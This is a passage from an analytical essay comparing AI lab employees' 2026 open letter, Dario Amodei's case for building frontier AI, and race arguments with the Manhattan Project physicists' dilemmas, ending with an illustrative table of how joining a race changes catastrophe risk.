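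The signatories said the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

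Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, thought this restraint was the letter's great strength. He pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign even if they doubted that the time to slow down had come or did not want to endorse a particular view of the risk. He also quoted a harsher reading by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of extinction from AI for many years. The letter opened by saying that AI could bring a much better future but "that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or more than 90 percent, and that if they disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. Szilard faced the same trade-off when he softened his petition and gained eleven signatures.

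Mowshowitz reprints an estimate, based on employee counts from LinkedIn, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of the first day, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google, including DeepMind. The Anthropic figure assumes 5,567 employees. If the company still had the 3,000 that Amodei mentioned in April, the share would be 18 percent. The true share is probably between the two. On either figure, most employees had not signed, even at Anthropic, whose staff are reportedly the most afraid.

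None of the seventy public comments mentions Franck, Szilard's petition or Rotblat, and Coxon didn't mention the bomb in his resignation statement. Three signatories did compare AI with nuclear physics. Leo Gao of OpenAI likened AI that builds better AI to a runaway chain reaction, and Will Yager of Anthropic wrote that AI, like splitting the atom, could bring immense benefit and immense risk. Alex Zhao of OpenAI wrote that Manhattan Project scientists thought they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere and ran the test anyway. That is unfair to the physicists, because the reaction they worried about involved nitrogen and they had calculated well before the test that it could not spread. Nobody at an AI lab can do a calculation like that about superintelligence, and Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal estimate.

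Amodei and Barak, who have both read Rhodes's history, signed the letter, but neither is among the three. Perhaps people collecting signatures don't want to mention a petition that the president never read. Ullas Gargi of Meta chose a more encouraging precedent, the treaty that saved the ozone layer. So the signatories have not made the comparison with 1945 themselves, and it is only partly a good one.

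The Chicago scientists were protesting against a nearly finished weapon, and the first one exploded five weeks after the Franck Report. The signatories of 2026 wrote before the development they fear most, though long after their employers had begun selling AI to the public. They could publish their letter, and newspapers covered it within hours. Some of their bosses signed too, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The equivalent in 1945 would have been Oppenheimer and Groves signing Szilard's petition. This makes the letter more impressive than the petition but also odder, because Amodei can slow down Anthropic, whereas Szilard could not have halted the bomb. The signatories answer that a company that slows down alone only falls behind.

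Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws made a more direct request, calling on the labs to set up an agreed framework for pacing among themselves immediately (statement on the New York State Assembly website, 2026). A few days later Coxon resigned, and Axios described the companies as going "full speed ahead" even as they begged for regulation. In six weeks the letter had made leaders more willing to talk about slowing down, but there was little sign yet that the labs were doing so.

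### Whether dread makes people act

There is a good case that dread leads people to leave or protest. Coxon had signed the letter first and gave up his shares when he left, and he told reporters he was leaving the industry altogether. Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth prominent safety-motivated departure or mass statement since 2023. The others include Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, Ilya Sutskever's and Jan Leike's from OpenAI, and the letter itself. Dread also lasts, as it did for Rotblat, who spent the rest of his life working against nuclear weapons and won the Nobel Peace Prize half a century after he left Los Alamos.

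What a departure achieves has little to do with how frightened the person is. By Lichtenberg's count, Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", about one million people saw it. Coxon's similar post seven months later passed 100 million views within days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing, because the public had turned against data centres in the intervening months.

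The opposing case also starts with Rotblat. He was unhappy at Los Alamos from the beginning but stayed for most of a year. He left because a fact about Germany removed his reason for being there, not because he had become more afraid. Other scientists had doubts too, and some turned them into a reason to carry on. Bird and Sherwin's *American Prometheus* describes how Robert Wilson, a young group leader at Los Alamos, called a meeting on "The Impact of the Gadget on Civilization" ("the gadget" was the bomb). Oppenheimer came and argued that the world needed to know about the weapon before it founded the United Nations, or the next war would begin with a weapon nobody had heard of. The people at the meeting went back to work believing that finishing on time would serve peace.

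Szilard asked Teller to sign the petition, but Teller declined. He wrote back that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, and that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls." The letter is striking because the guilt in it sounds real and also serves as an excuse for doing nothing.

At the labs, too, there are signs that fear doesn't always make people leave. Marks says the senior staff are the most concerned, though they have had years to leave and ought to be the calmest if fear drove people out. That is one man's impression, and many of them joined because they were already afraid, but it does mean that a person can be very frightened and still have a long career. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, signed the July letter and wrote under it that building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them is "objectively, an insane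 and suicidal thing to do", though her own company is doing it. Leike left OpenAI in protest and now works at Anthropic. Goedecke mentions that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined OpenAI in September 2026, citing a meaningful risk of losing control of AI "in the very near term". Coxon had just left the industry over much the same risk.

People who share a fear can evidently draw opposite conclusions from it, depending on what they think would happen without them. Lab staff are in a worse position to test that belief than Rotblat was. He had told himself that he was working on the bomb because Germany might build one, and an intelligence report was enough to remove that reason. No single report could do the same for someone who stays at a lab because a less careful company would otherwise build powerful AI first, since there is nearly always another company.

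## Responsibility and the case for building what one fears

A person who stays at a lab because a less careful company would take its place is making an argument about responsibility. In its strongest form, the argument is that a few people see what a technology can do before governments or the public do, and if they keep away from it, others who worry less will build it. If they take part, they learn how it works, they can build it more carefully, and they give powerful people a reason to listen when they ask for limits. The history of the bomb gives this some support. The scientists who defeated the bill for military control in 1946 got a hearing in Washington largely because they had built the weapon, and equally worried physicists who had sat out the war would have found it harder to get one.

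Dario Amodei is the best-known holder of this view, and he has a particular physicist in mind.

### Amodei's choice of Szilard

Emily Chang asked him in *Inside Anthropic* whether he saw parallels between himself and Oppenheimer. He answered, "The figure I most identified with was Leo Szilard," whom he described as the man who first had the idea of a chain reaction. He said that "larger-than-life personalities" who try to be at the centre of everything would not get the world through this, and in some ways he saw Oppenheimer as "a failure case". He thought AI could end well only with "checks and balances everywhere", because so many powerful actors had interests in it.

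He did not explain what Oppenheimer had failed at. Perhaps he meant that Oppenheimer held the best position in the project and used it to help approve the bombing of cities. Or he may have meant that a country that relies on one brilliant man has nothing left when that man loses his standing, as Oppenheimer did in 1954. The remark about checks and balances suggests the second reading.

By choosing Szilard, Amodei claims to have seen early what others missed, and the claim is reasonable. At OpenAI he worked on scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. He told Chang that few people then believed scaling would make models smarter. He also claims to have seen the danger along with the opportunity, as Szilard did.

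Szilard and Amodei even seem to share a temperament. According to The New York Review of Books, Szilard "invariably foresaw the worst" and, after leaving Berlin in 1933, always lived with two packed suitcases. Weinberg's *Visiting Anthropic's Favorite Atomic Author* (2026) mentions that Amodei used computers with no internet connection to write early memos at OpenAI, in case of hackers, and worried about being kidnapped in China.

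The comparison with Szilard is weakest on power. Szilard never ran a laboratory and disliked being tied to a job or even a home. The physicist Viktor Weisskopf called him an intellectual bumblebee. Amodei runs one of the most valuable companies in the world, so his position is much closer to that of Oppenheimer, who directed a laboratory. He told Chang that he talks to the whole staff for an hour every two weeks, and that he feels they are "on the same page as me". An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), puts him among the "larger-than-life" chief executives who act as prophets, the type he told Chang would not help. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it listed the end of humanity and Amodei's reputation among the risks to investors.

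Still, Amodei's unease about this is not new. In August 2025 he was angry at the suggestion that he thought only he could build AI safely, and called it an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*; Huang runs the chip company Nvidia). That November he told *60 Minutes* that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few AI leaders, himself included, deciding the technology's future (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*). In the longer Bloomberg interview he pointed to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint and remove board members (The Indie Feed, 2026, *The Exponential Frontier*). So the choice of Szilard reflects how Amodei would like power over AI to work more than the power he has.

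### What Szilard managed to do

Szilard's first attempt to control the bomb was his patent. The War Office saw no reason to keep it secret, so in 1936 he assigned it to the Admiralty, which kept it secret. This worked in a narrow sense, since the British authorities did not publish the patent until 1949. But he could not raise enough money to test the elements systematically, and the ones he did test disappointed him. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to suggest dropping the patent. Within days, Hahn and Strassmann found their barium. A few weeks later Szilard cabled the Admiralty in London to disregard his letter. He had foreseen the weapon years before anyone could build it, but German physicists turned out not to need the patent he had kept secret.

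Szilard did much better in America. In 1939 he founded the Association for Scientific Collaboration to pay for chain-reaction research with Fermi, according to *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*. He borrowed $2,000 to rent radium, and that March he and Walter Zinn used it at Columbia University to show that uranium gives off extra neutrons when it splits. He also instigated the letter that Einstein sent to Roosevelt in August.

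Szilard did his best technical work next, on a uranium and graphite reactor he planned with Fermi. Their early graphite absorbed too many neutrons. Szilard suspected boron, a common impurity, and pestered the manufacturers until they made purer graphite. German physicists also tested graphite, got a bad result, and turned to heavy water, which was very scarce. When the Chicago reactor ran in December 1942, Szilard shook Fermi's hand and told him the day would go down as a black one in the history of mankind.

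Without Szilard, the bomb would probably have come a little later. The American effort drifted for about two years after his letter, until Oliphant's visit revived it, and, as Toby Ord pointed out, other physicists thought of the chain reaction as soon as they heard about fission. Mark Wolverton, a science writer interviewed by Five Books, is therefore too generous when he calls Szilard "a major force in starting the whole atomic bomb effort" and credits him with the letter that started the Manhattan Project. Szilard's smaller role makes him less guilty than he sometimes felt, but also a poorer example of what one far-sighted person can do.

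Szilard had spent three years asking the government to take the bomb seriously before it put General Groves in charge of the work. By the time the reactor worked, Szilard had lost what influence he had. Groves distrusted him almost immediately and drafted an order to intern him as an enemy alien for the rest of the war. Only Stimson's refusal to sign it stopped him, and security agents followed Szilard instead. Szilard kept a post at the Chicago laboratory, but he had no say in the project's direction and had to give up his rights in his nuclear inventions to the government.

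In May 1945 Szilard tried to regain some influence over the bomb. He took the train to South Carolina to warn James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make secretary of state, about an arms race. Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage. Szilard later recalled thinking, on the way back to the station, that the world might have been better off if he had been born in America and gone into politics, and Byrnes had been born in Hungary and studied physics. *The scientists, the statesmen, and the bomb* describes how he went on to Washington and tried to convince Oppenheimer that the United States should not use the bomb on Japanese cities. By Szilard's account, Oppenheimer thought the Russians would understand if the Americans told them beforehand, and Szilard replied that they would understand only too well. His petition followed, but it never reached the president.

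Szilard had somewhat more success after the war. He was among the scientists who lobbied against military control of atomic energy. In 1960 he met the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in New York and won his support for a direct line between Moscow and Washington. The two governments set one up in 1963, although others had proposed it too. In 1962 he founded the Council for a Livable World, which raises money for Senate candidates who favour arms control. One of the first candidates it supported, George McGovern, won his seat by fewer than 600 votes. When Szilard died in 1964, the United States alone had close to 30,000 warheads.

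Szilard's biographer, Lanouette, thinks he is little known partly because he was too far ahead of his time. Szilard was usually right, but officials usually ignored him. He held that "it is not necessary to succeed in order to persevere". That is a good principle for a campaigner, but it is alarming when applied to building something that might kill everyone.

His career supports only part of the lesson. Being early and knowing the physics got him involved, and he did useful work. But almost every time he wanted a limit on the weapon, he needed the agreement of someone with more authority, and during the war he never got it.

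### Anthropic's wager

Anthropic presents its own case as a bet. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should think and behave, the company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than to leave it to others. Daniela Amodei made the case in friendlier terms in her interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), saying that the founders wanted an organisation with safety and responsibility "at the forefront" and were running towards something, not away from OpenAI. She calls this attitude "radical" responsibility, and it covers issues from weapons of mass destruction to child safety.

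Dario Amodei argues that a careful company at the front can make other companies more careful, through what he calls a race to the top. He told Chang in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that this happens partly through imitation. Anthropic does research on interpretability, which means working out what goes on inside a model, and Google DeepMind takes it up because it looks interesting. Companies also want to avoid embarrassment, since those that don't follow a good practice will look bad once most of the industry does. He said some rivals "copy us while they're attacking us". In his account, commercial success matters because it gives Anthropic "the ability to pull the ecosystem along".

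Amodei has some evidence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, he said that Anthropic had released its first model later than it could have, and that competitors had followed it in publishing a scaling policy. Such a policy promises which safeguards a company will have in place before its models reach dangerous levels of ability. It is easy to check that a rival has published a policy, but much harder to find out whether it would have written one anyway or keeps to it under pressure.

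The strongest example is from 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Amodei told Chang that this had hurt the company "enormously" and that a company in second place would have struggled to do it. No scientist on the Manhattan Project could have made such a decision. But Amodei mentioned in the same answer that Mythos had "incredibly accelerated research within Anthropic", so the company was using a dangerous tool it had kept from the public to build the next one faster. It is possible to think that Anthropic was right to withhold Mythos and also that the episode brought what its staff fear a little closer.

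### The 10 to 25 percent

In October 2023 Amodei said on the podcast The Logan Bartlett Show that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation might be between 10 and 25 percent. When an interviewer asked in September 2025 for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity, he said he hated the term but gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). In 2026 Chang cited the 10 to 25 percent range to him as the chance of civilisational collapse, and he accepted it.

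These three descriptions of disaster differ, and only the interviewer's 2025 definition clearly means that everyone dies. His number is not unusual. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists it alongside Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for human extinction and Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20 percent.

Asked by Chang whether something Anthropic built could cause the collapse, he said he certainly hoped not. He thought the risk came from the technology itself and from the number of countries and companies involved, and that new companies would fill any gap the old ones left. He compared Anthropic to an airline that is ten times safer than its competitors but still cannot promise never to crash. When Chang said that nobody would board a plane with a 25 percent chance of crashing, he agreed that "25% is too high" and said the goal was to make it much lower.

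The airline comparison has an important flaw. Passengers who distrust an airline can stay at home, and a crash kills only the people on board and perhaps some on the ground. By Amodei's own figures, each AI company's risks fall on everyone. He told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that a person who leaves to follow his own vision is at least "responsible for your own mistakes", according to The Singju Post's *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei* (2026). That is an attractive reason to start most companies, but it is less convincing when the company's worst mistake would harm people who never heard the vision.

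According to the summary published with the longer interview, he also argued that Anthropic's actions lower the probability more than they raise it. If the summary is accurate, he grants that they do some of both. He doesn't seem to have said publicly what the probability would be if Anthropic did not exist, so nobody can check the claim. His range is the same in 2026 as it was in 2023, although Anthropic went from a small competitor to the leader in those nearly three years. The unchanged range does not refute him, because the risk might have risen without Anthropic, but it is not evidence that the wager is working either.

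### Starting without steering

The obvious objection is that Szilard helped start something he could not control, so Amodei has taken a cautionary example as his model. Szilard started because he feared a German bomb, but the American programme kept growing after the German one had failed. RealClearBooks' *The Oppenheimer of AI* (2026), a review of Sebastian Mallaby's book on DeepMind, describes a similar pattern among the AI companies. By the reviewer's account, Mallaby concludes that competition has swept aside the people inside the companies who were meant to keep AI safe, along with the systems and personal commitments meant to do the same.

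Nate Soares, who compared AI to an unsafe bridge after the July letter, goes further. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that companies grow their models through training and cannot choose what goals the models end up with. They argue that a superintelligence made this way would kill everyone, even if its makers were careful. On this view, a safety-minded lab mostly adds money, talent and respectability to a field that ought to stop. Its founders also have less excuse than those of other labs, because they build AI while accepting that the danger is real.

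Soares and Amodei disagree about whether a developer's caution can make a superintelligence safer. Who builds one first matters a great deal if a cautious developer can make it noticeably safer than a reckless one can, but caution makes little difference if present methods give nobody that ability. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence is awkward for Amodei's position, though a company without a plan today might still find one. Soares's certainty is also hard to justify, since nobody has built a superintelligence and observed how it behaves.

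Amodei's response to this objection is not his best work. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned against thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way. Mowshowitz liked much of the essay, but wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was "at his weakest when he is criticising those more worried than he is."

His better reply is that the head of a company has power that Szilard lacked. Szilard needed Einstein's signature to reach a president. When Amodei wrote 38 pages about humanity receiving "almost unimaginable power", Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the warning from an advance copy. Amodei also makes decisions of the kind Groves could exclude Szilard from. He withheld Mythos, and he told Chang that the company had given up several hundred million dollars, then a large part of its revenue, by cutting off customers in China. He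 also used his standing to ask for limits, as the argument says he should, when he signed the July letter.

This answers the comparison with Szilard fairly well, but it is a weaker defense of the wager, because Amodei's power depends on staying in front. Fortune reports him saying that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and makes things harder for itself with its safety work. He can hold back one model because the company sells others, but he has to keep building better ones to remain able to hold anything back. He told Chang that he does not believe in shutting the technology down. Szilard had no investors and hardly any possessions, and he flew to Geneva during the Cuban missile crisis. He could say whatever he liked to anyone who would see him, though very few of them could act on what he said.

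A company head who thought AI development had become too dangerous could stop his own company's part in it, an option Szilard never had. Amodei's argument for not stopping is that powerful AI is coming regardless, which is the premise of Anthropic's bet.

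## Inevitability and the belief in a race

The physicists of the 1940s held a similar premise. They reasoned that once the world knew about fission, some country would build the bomb, and a scientist could influence only which country it was. If that is true, it is hard to blame anyone for building what someone else would soon have built.

The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita thinks the same reasoning is at work in AI. In *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), he searched Rhodes's history for the reasons physicists kept working on something they knew could wipe out humanity. Several reminded him of what AI developers say now, and he concluded that if superintelligence is feasible, someone is extremely likely to build it.

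Tallarita's list starts with a remark in Rhodes's foreword to the 25th-anniversary edition, that "the scientific method doesn't filter for benevolence." Rhodes was mocking film directors who see a Faustian bargain in the story. He wrote that the scientists had no evil machine they might have hidden from the generals, only a new insight into a reaction older than the earth. Tallarita pairs this with Oppenheimer's comment that scientists find the deep things "because it was possible to find them." Both remarks are about knowledge, and neither implies that a government had to spend billions turning that knowledge into a weapon. Tallarita extends the claim to the weapon when he writes that if the bomb was inevitable, there is no point in asking whether anyone should build it.

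The argument about rivals comes from a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote for the British government in 1940. They said the bomb would be practically irresistible, but that the wind would spread its radioactive material and kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. But they thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was already developing one. They said no shelter would protect a city, so the best way to deter Germany from using a bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar weapon."

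Frisch and Peierls also badly underestimated how much uranium a bomb would take. According to Rhodes in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, they calculated that it needed about one pound of pure uranium-235 and that the factory to separate it would cost no more than a battleship. Rhodes said the true amount is about 125 pounds. Their error must have made a German bomb look closer than it was, and a British one more affordable.

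James Chadwick, the British physicist who had discovered the neutron, said in a 1969 interview that he realised in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was "not only possible—it was inevitable." He thought other people would soon have the same ideas and some country would act on them. He started taking sleeping pills that spring and said he had not missed a night in 28 years. In 1943 he became head of the British mission to the Manhattan Project. Five countries had tested a bomb by the time of the interview, so hindsight may have made him remember being more certain than he was, but the sleeping pills suggest that he was frightened in 1941.

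### The same reasoning at the labs

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in 2026 that he could not understand why people who expect AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future." The technology newsletter Platformer pointed out that his own proposals fit Meta's commercial interests, but the question is fair. The usual answer is that somebody will build it anyway. Anthropic gives that answer in its constitution for Claude, and Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable."

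Jared Kaplan used the argument to explain why Anthropic, in early 2026, dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. According to *The AI Race*, an unsigned web essay, Kaplan said it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead."

None of these statements mentions the bomb. Amodei took his image of a technological adolescence from a film in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived theirs. Kaplan talked about competitors, as an executive in any industry might. Leopold Aschenbrenner did compare the contest with China to the Manhattan Project, but only after he had left OpenAI. *Notes on Dark Sun* also describes a race with China, and attributes it to each country's fear that the other could gain the upper hand.

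The best evidence that AI researchers connect the bomb with inevitability is second-hand. Patel told Rhodes in 2023 that the researchers who recommended the book to him saw scaling laws as their version of Szilard's chain reaction, an early hint from which they could extrapolate to something enormous. He guessed that in their own minds they had reached "page 400", which would imply that they thought they knew how their own story would end.

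### Fission, a bomb, and a bomb by 1945

People who call the bomb inevitable may mean that someone was bound to discover fission, that some country was bound to build a bomb eventually, or that a bomb was bound to exist by 1945. They often use evidence for the first claim to support the third.

The discovery of fission does look inevitable. The Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez read about it in a newspaper while having his hair cut. He ran to his laboratory with the haircut half done, took some equipment off the shelf and saw the reaction for himself. He told Rhodes that he had discovered fission "two days too late". Physicists in many places had the same experience, because the experiment fitted on a bench and needed nothing new. If Hahn and Strassmann had missed it in December 1938, somebody else would probably have found it within a year or two.

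The date of fission's discovery was partly luck. If Fermi had recognised fission when he produced it in 1934, governments would have had five years of peace in which to think about the bomb, or to start building it. Instead, Hahn and Strassmann discovered it less than nine months before the war in Europe began.

It is harder to say whether some country was bound to build a bomb eventually. Patel asked Rhodes whether the bomb might never have existed without the Second World War. Rhodes said he had wondered about this for years and had come to think it was "essentially inevitable", though it might have arrived more slowly. He said every country with the industry to attempt a bomb had begun thinking about one as soon as news of fission was out, and he listed France, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and Japan. Governments also had motives that would have outlasted the war. Tallarita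 notes that Rhodes cites the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, who found that countries without nuclear weapons never accepted the nuclear powers' claim that only the nuclear powers needed them for their security.

The Soviet test of August 1949, only four years after the first American one, is good evidence that a country cannot keep such a weapon to itself for long. It is much weaker evidence that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb if the United States had not, because the Soviet program had help from the American one. Soviet spies had brought out a great deal of information from the Manhattan Project, and Hiroshima had shown Stalin that the weapon worked. Even the Soviet wartime effort owed something to the American one, because Soviet scientists noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing and guessed why. The Soviet Union probably would have built a bomb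 in time anyway, given how many states have wanted one since.

An atomic bomb by 1945 was almost certainly not inevitable. The Manhattan Project had 130,000 workers and, in its most expensive year, took about 0.4 percent of American national income. No other country came close to that during the war. Wellerstein (2016) notes in *FDR and the bomb* that several powers had research programmes but only the United States went on to production. President Roosevelt approved that step in June 1942 by writing "VB OK FDR" on the covering letter of a report from Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Wellerstein writes that there would have been no atomic bomb in the Second World War without Roosevelt's decisions.

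Roosevelt might easily have decided against building the bomb. Bush and Conant promised him one by early 1944, but it took about a year and a half longer. If he had known the true date, he might have preferred to spend the money on aircraft, as the German leadership did.

### What the Germans were doing

The fear of a German bomb was well founded at first. On 24 April 1939, more than three months before Einstein signed his letter to Roosevelt, the chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the Reich War Ministry about the military possibilities of fission (Schaaf 2025, *Heisenberg, Hitler and the "Uranium Club"*).

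Historians usually say that the Germans considered building a bomb in 1942 and decided against it. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the German economy was already short of materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the uranium project, could not promise that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Wellerstein (2015) writes in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that the Germans also thought it extremely unlikely that the Americans or anyone else would succeed.

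Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler's Atomic Bomb”?*, disagree with part of this account. They used the Manhattan Project's costs, staffing and facilities to work out what Germany could have managed. They concluded that a uranium bomb was out of reach, but that Germany might have made a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an aggressive, coordinated project by about the middle of 1940. German scientists never understood the bomb as well as Frisch and Peierls did, and nobody asked them to. On this account, Germany never started a bomb programme, so it is wrong to say that the programme failed.

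Rhodes tells an anecdote that supports them. Bohr brought a rough sketch from Heisenberg out of Denmark, and when the physicists at Los Alamos saw it, Hans Bethe asked, "Are the Germans trying to throw a reactor down on us?" Wellerstein, by contrast, thinks the Germans knew of the same possibilities as the Americans but judged the work harder and riskier than the Americans did. Whoever is right, Frisch and Peierls wrote their warning while Germany could still have started in time, and Roosevelt approved full production about two years after Germany had lost that chance.

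The Germans did not even have a working reactor. Heisenberg's last attempt, in April 1945, used natural uranium, with heavy water rather than graphite to slow the neutrons; Fermi and Szilard had withheld their measurements on graphite. In 1947 Heisenberg claimed in *Nature* that his pile had fallen "just" short and needed only a little more uranium. Park, Robertson and colleagues tested this claim in *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* (2026) by modelling the pile from its surviving materials and documents. Lee reports in *Nazi Germany Couldn't Have Built a Working Reactor, Let Alone a Bomb* (2026) that the pile was nowhere near a self-sustaining reaction, which Fermi's team had achieved more than two years earlier.

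### How the race ended without stopping the work

American fear of a German bomb peaked in the summer of 1942, just as the Germans were losing interest. Arthur Compton wrote to Bush that June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs would be ready. Wellerstein thinks Compton was sincere, but Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own colleagues and had started earlier. The memo also helped him get the faster American programme he wanted.

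The Allies slowly found out that he was wrong. The British had better spies, among them Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for a German scientific publisher. They could follow Heisenberg's movements far more easily than they would have expected if he were running a secret weapons project, and they saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German work was making no progress, and they told the Americans.

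In January 1944 Groves wrote that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely, but he was not satisfied with the evidence, which he called "indirect and negative". The Germans had raw material and had shown an early interest, and he could not ignore the danger until someone explained those facts away. He had a point, since spies who see no factory may have looked in the wrong place. But almost no evidence from outside Germany could meet his standard of proof.

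In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that the United States was "probably in a race with the enemy." By June he was using the past tense, telling some of the same men that it had been in a serious race early in the effort. Late that November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies, reported that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. His team had read captured papers, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. Groves seems to have still had some doubt until the Allies seized the German scientists and their material in the spring of 1945.

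So senior officials had strong reason to think the race was over at least a year before Hiroshima, and only Rotblat left for that reason. One reason the others carried on is that the purpose of the bomb had been changing for some time. In June 1943, while Bush still feared that the Germans were ahead, he and Roosevelt briefly discussed using it against Japan. Bush tried to explain that this would change the programme's emphasis, but noted afterwards that he did not think he had succeeded. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might, "after mature consideration", use it on the Japanese. Japan had no bomb to deter, so Frisch and Peierls's argument for a counter-threat did not apply.

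The other reason is ordinary momentum. By 1944 the government had built the factories, and thousands of people had spent years on the work. The war against Japan was still killing Americans, and no one in authority had promised to stop if Germany dropped out. The scientists had joined because they believed they were racing Germany, but they had never made their work conditional on there being a race.

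### The race that was not there

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who studies risks of human extinction, drew the opposite lesson from this history. In a 2022 essay based mainly on Rhodes's history and Daniel Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine*, he argued that good and brilliant people had twice rushed to build terrible weapons because they wrongly believed a totalitarian enemy was doing the same.

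His first example is Szilard and the German bomb. The second is Ellsberg himself, who joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, in the late 1950s. The Air Force and the CIA were then warning of a "missile gap". They expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles, possibly as early as 1959, which could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and declined to join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect from it.

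In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted of turning missiles out "like sausages". Ellsberg realised that the Soviet Union had passed up its one chance to gain a decisive lead, which was hard to reconcile with a plan for world conquest. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had been working "conscientiously, obsessively, on a wrong problem".

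Belfield believed that the scientists had brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade and the missiles by about five years. He worried that AI researchers would one day back a crash programme for fear of a rival, most likely China. He advised them to first make very sure that the rival was really racing, to be wary of demands for secrecy, and to remember that no crash programme can succeed without its experts.

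The essay is persuasive about 1944 but less so about 1939. Belfield conceded that the physicists were arguably right to join, given what they knew, and Popp and colleagues' work supports this, since a determined Germany might have built a few bombs. Officials can also underestimate a rival, as some Americans did when they guessed that the Soviet Union would need ten years to build a bomb. A government that waits for proof of a rival's programme may get it too late.

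A further difficulty with the comparison to AI is that Groves had to guess what Heisenberg was doing, while anyone at Anthropic can try a competitor's new model on the day it comes out. Rival AI companies plainly exist and are hurrying, but nobody can observe how fast they would go if the others slowed down. The Germans did not know about the Manhattan Project, so they never sped up in response to it, whereas AI companies watch one another closely. When competition leads Anthropic to drop a promise to pause, its competitors gain a reason not to make one.

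### How certain the rivals must be

A calculation with invented numbers, which are not estimates of the real risk, shows how much depends on what the others would do. Suppose the chance of disaster is 25 percent if other companies build a dangerous AI and 20 percent if a more careful lab builds it. If the careful lab joins in, someone certainly builds the AI, and the risk is 20 percent. If it stays out, the others build it with probability *p*, and the risk is 25 percent multiplied by *p*.

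| Chance that others build it anyway (*p*) | Risk if the careful lab stays out | Risk if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 20% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 20% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 15% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% | 20% |

Joining lowers the risk only if *p* is above 80 percent. At 60 percent, the careful lab adds five percentage points of risk even though it is safer than its rivals, so believing that somebody will probably build it is not enough to show that joining lowers the risk.

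The threshold is the careful lab's risk divided by the others' risk, so it depends on how much difference care makes. If the careful lab could cut the risk to 10 percent, joining would make sense whenever *p* was above 40 percent. If it could cut the risk only to 24 percent, *p* would have to exceed 96 percent. If a rival still had an even chance of finishing first after the careful lab joined, the risk of joining would rise to 22.5 percent and the threshold to 90 percent.

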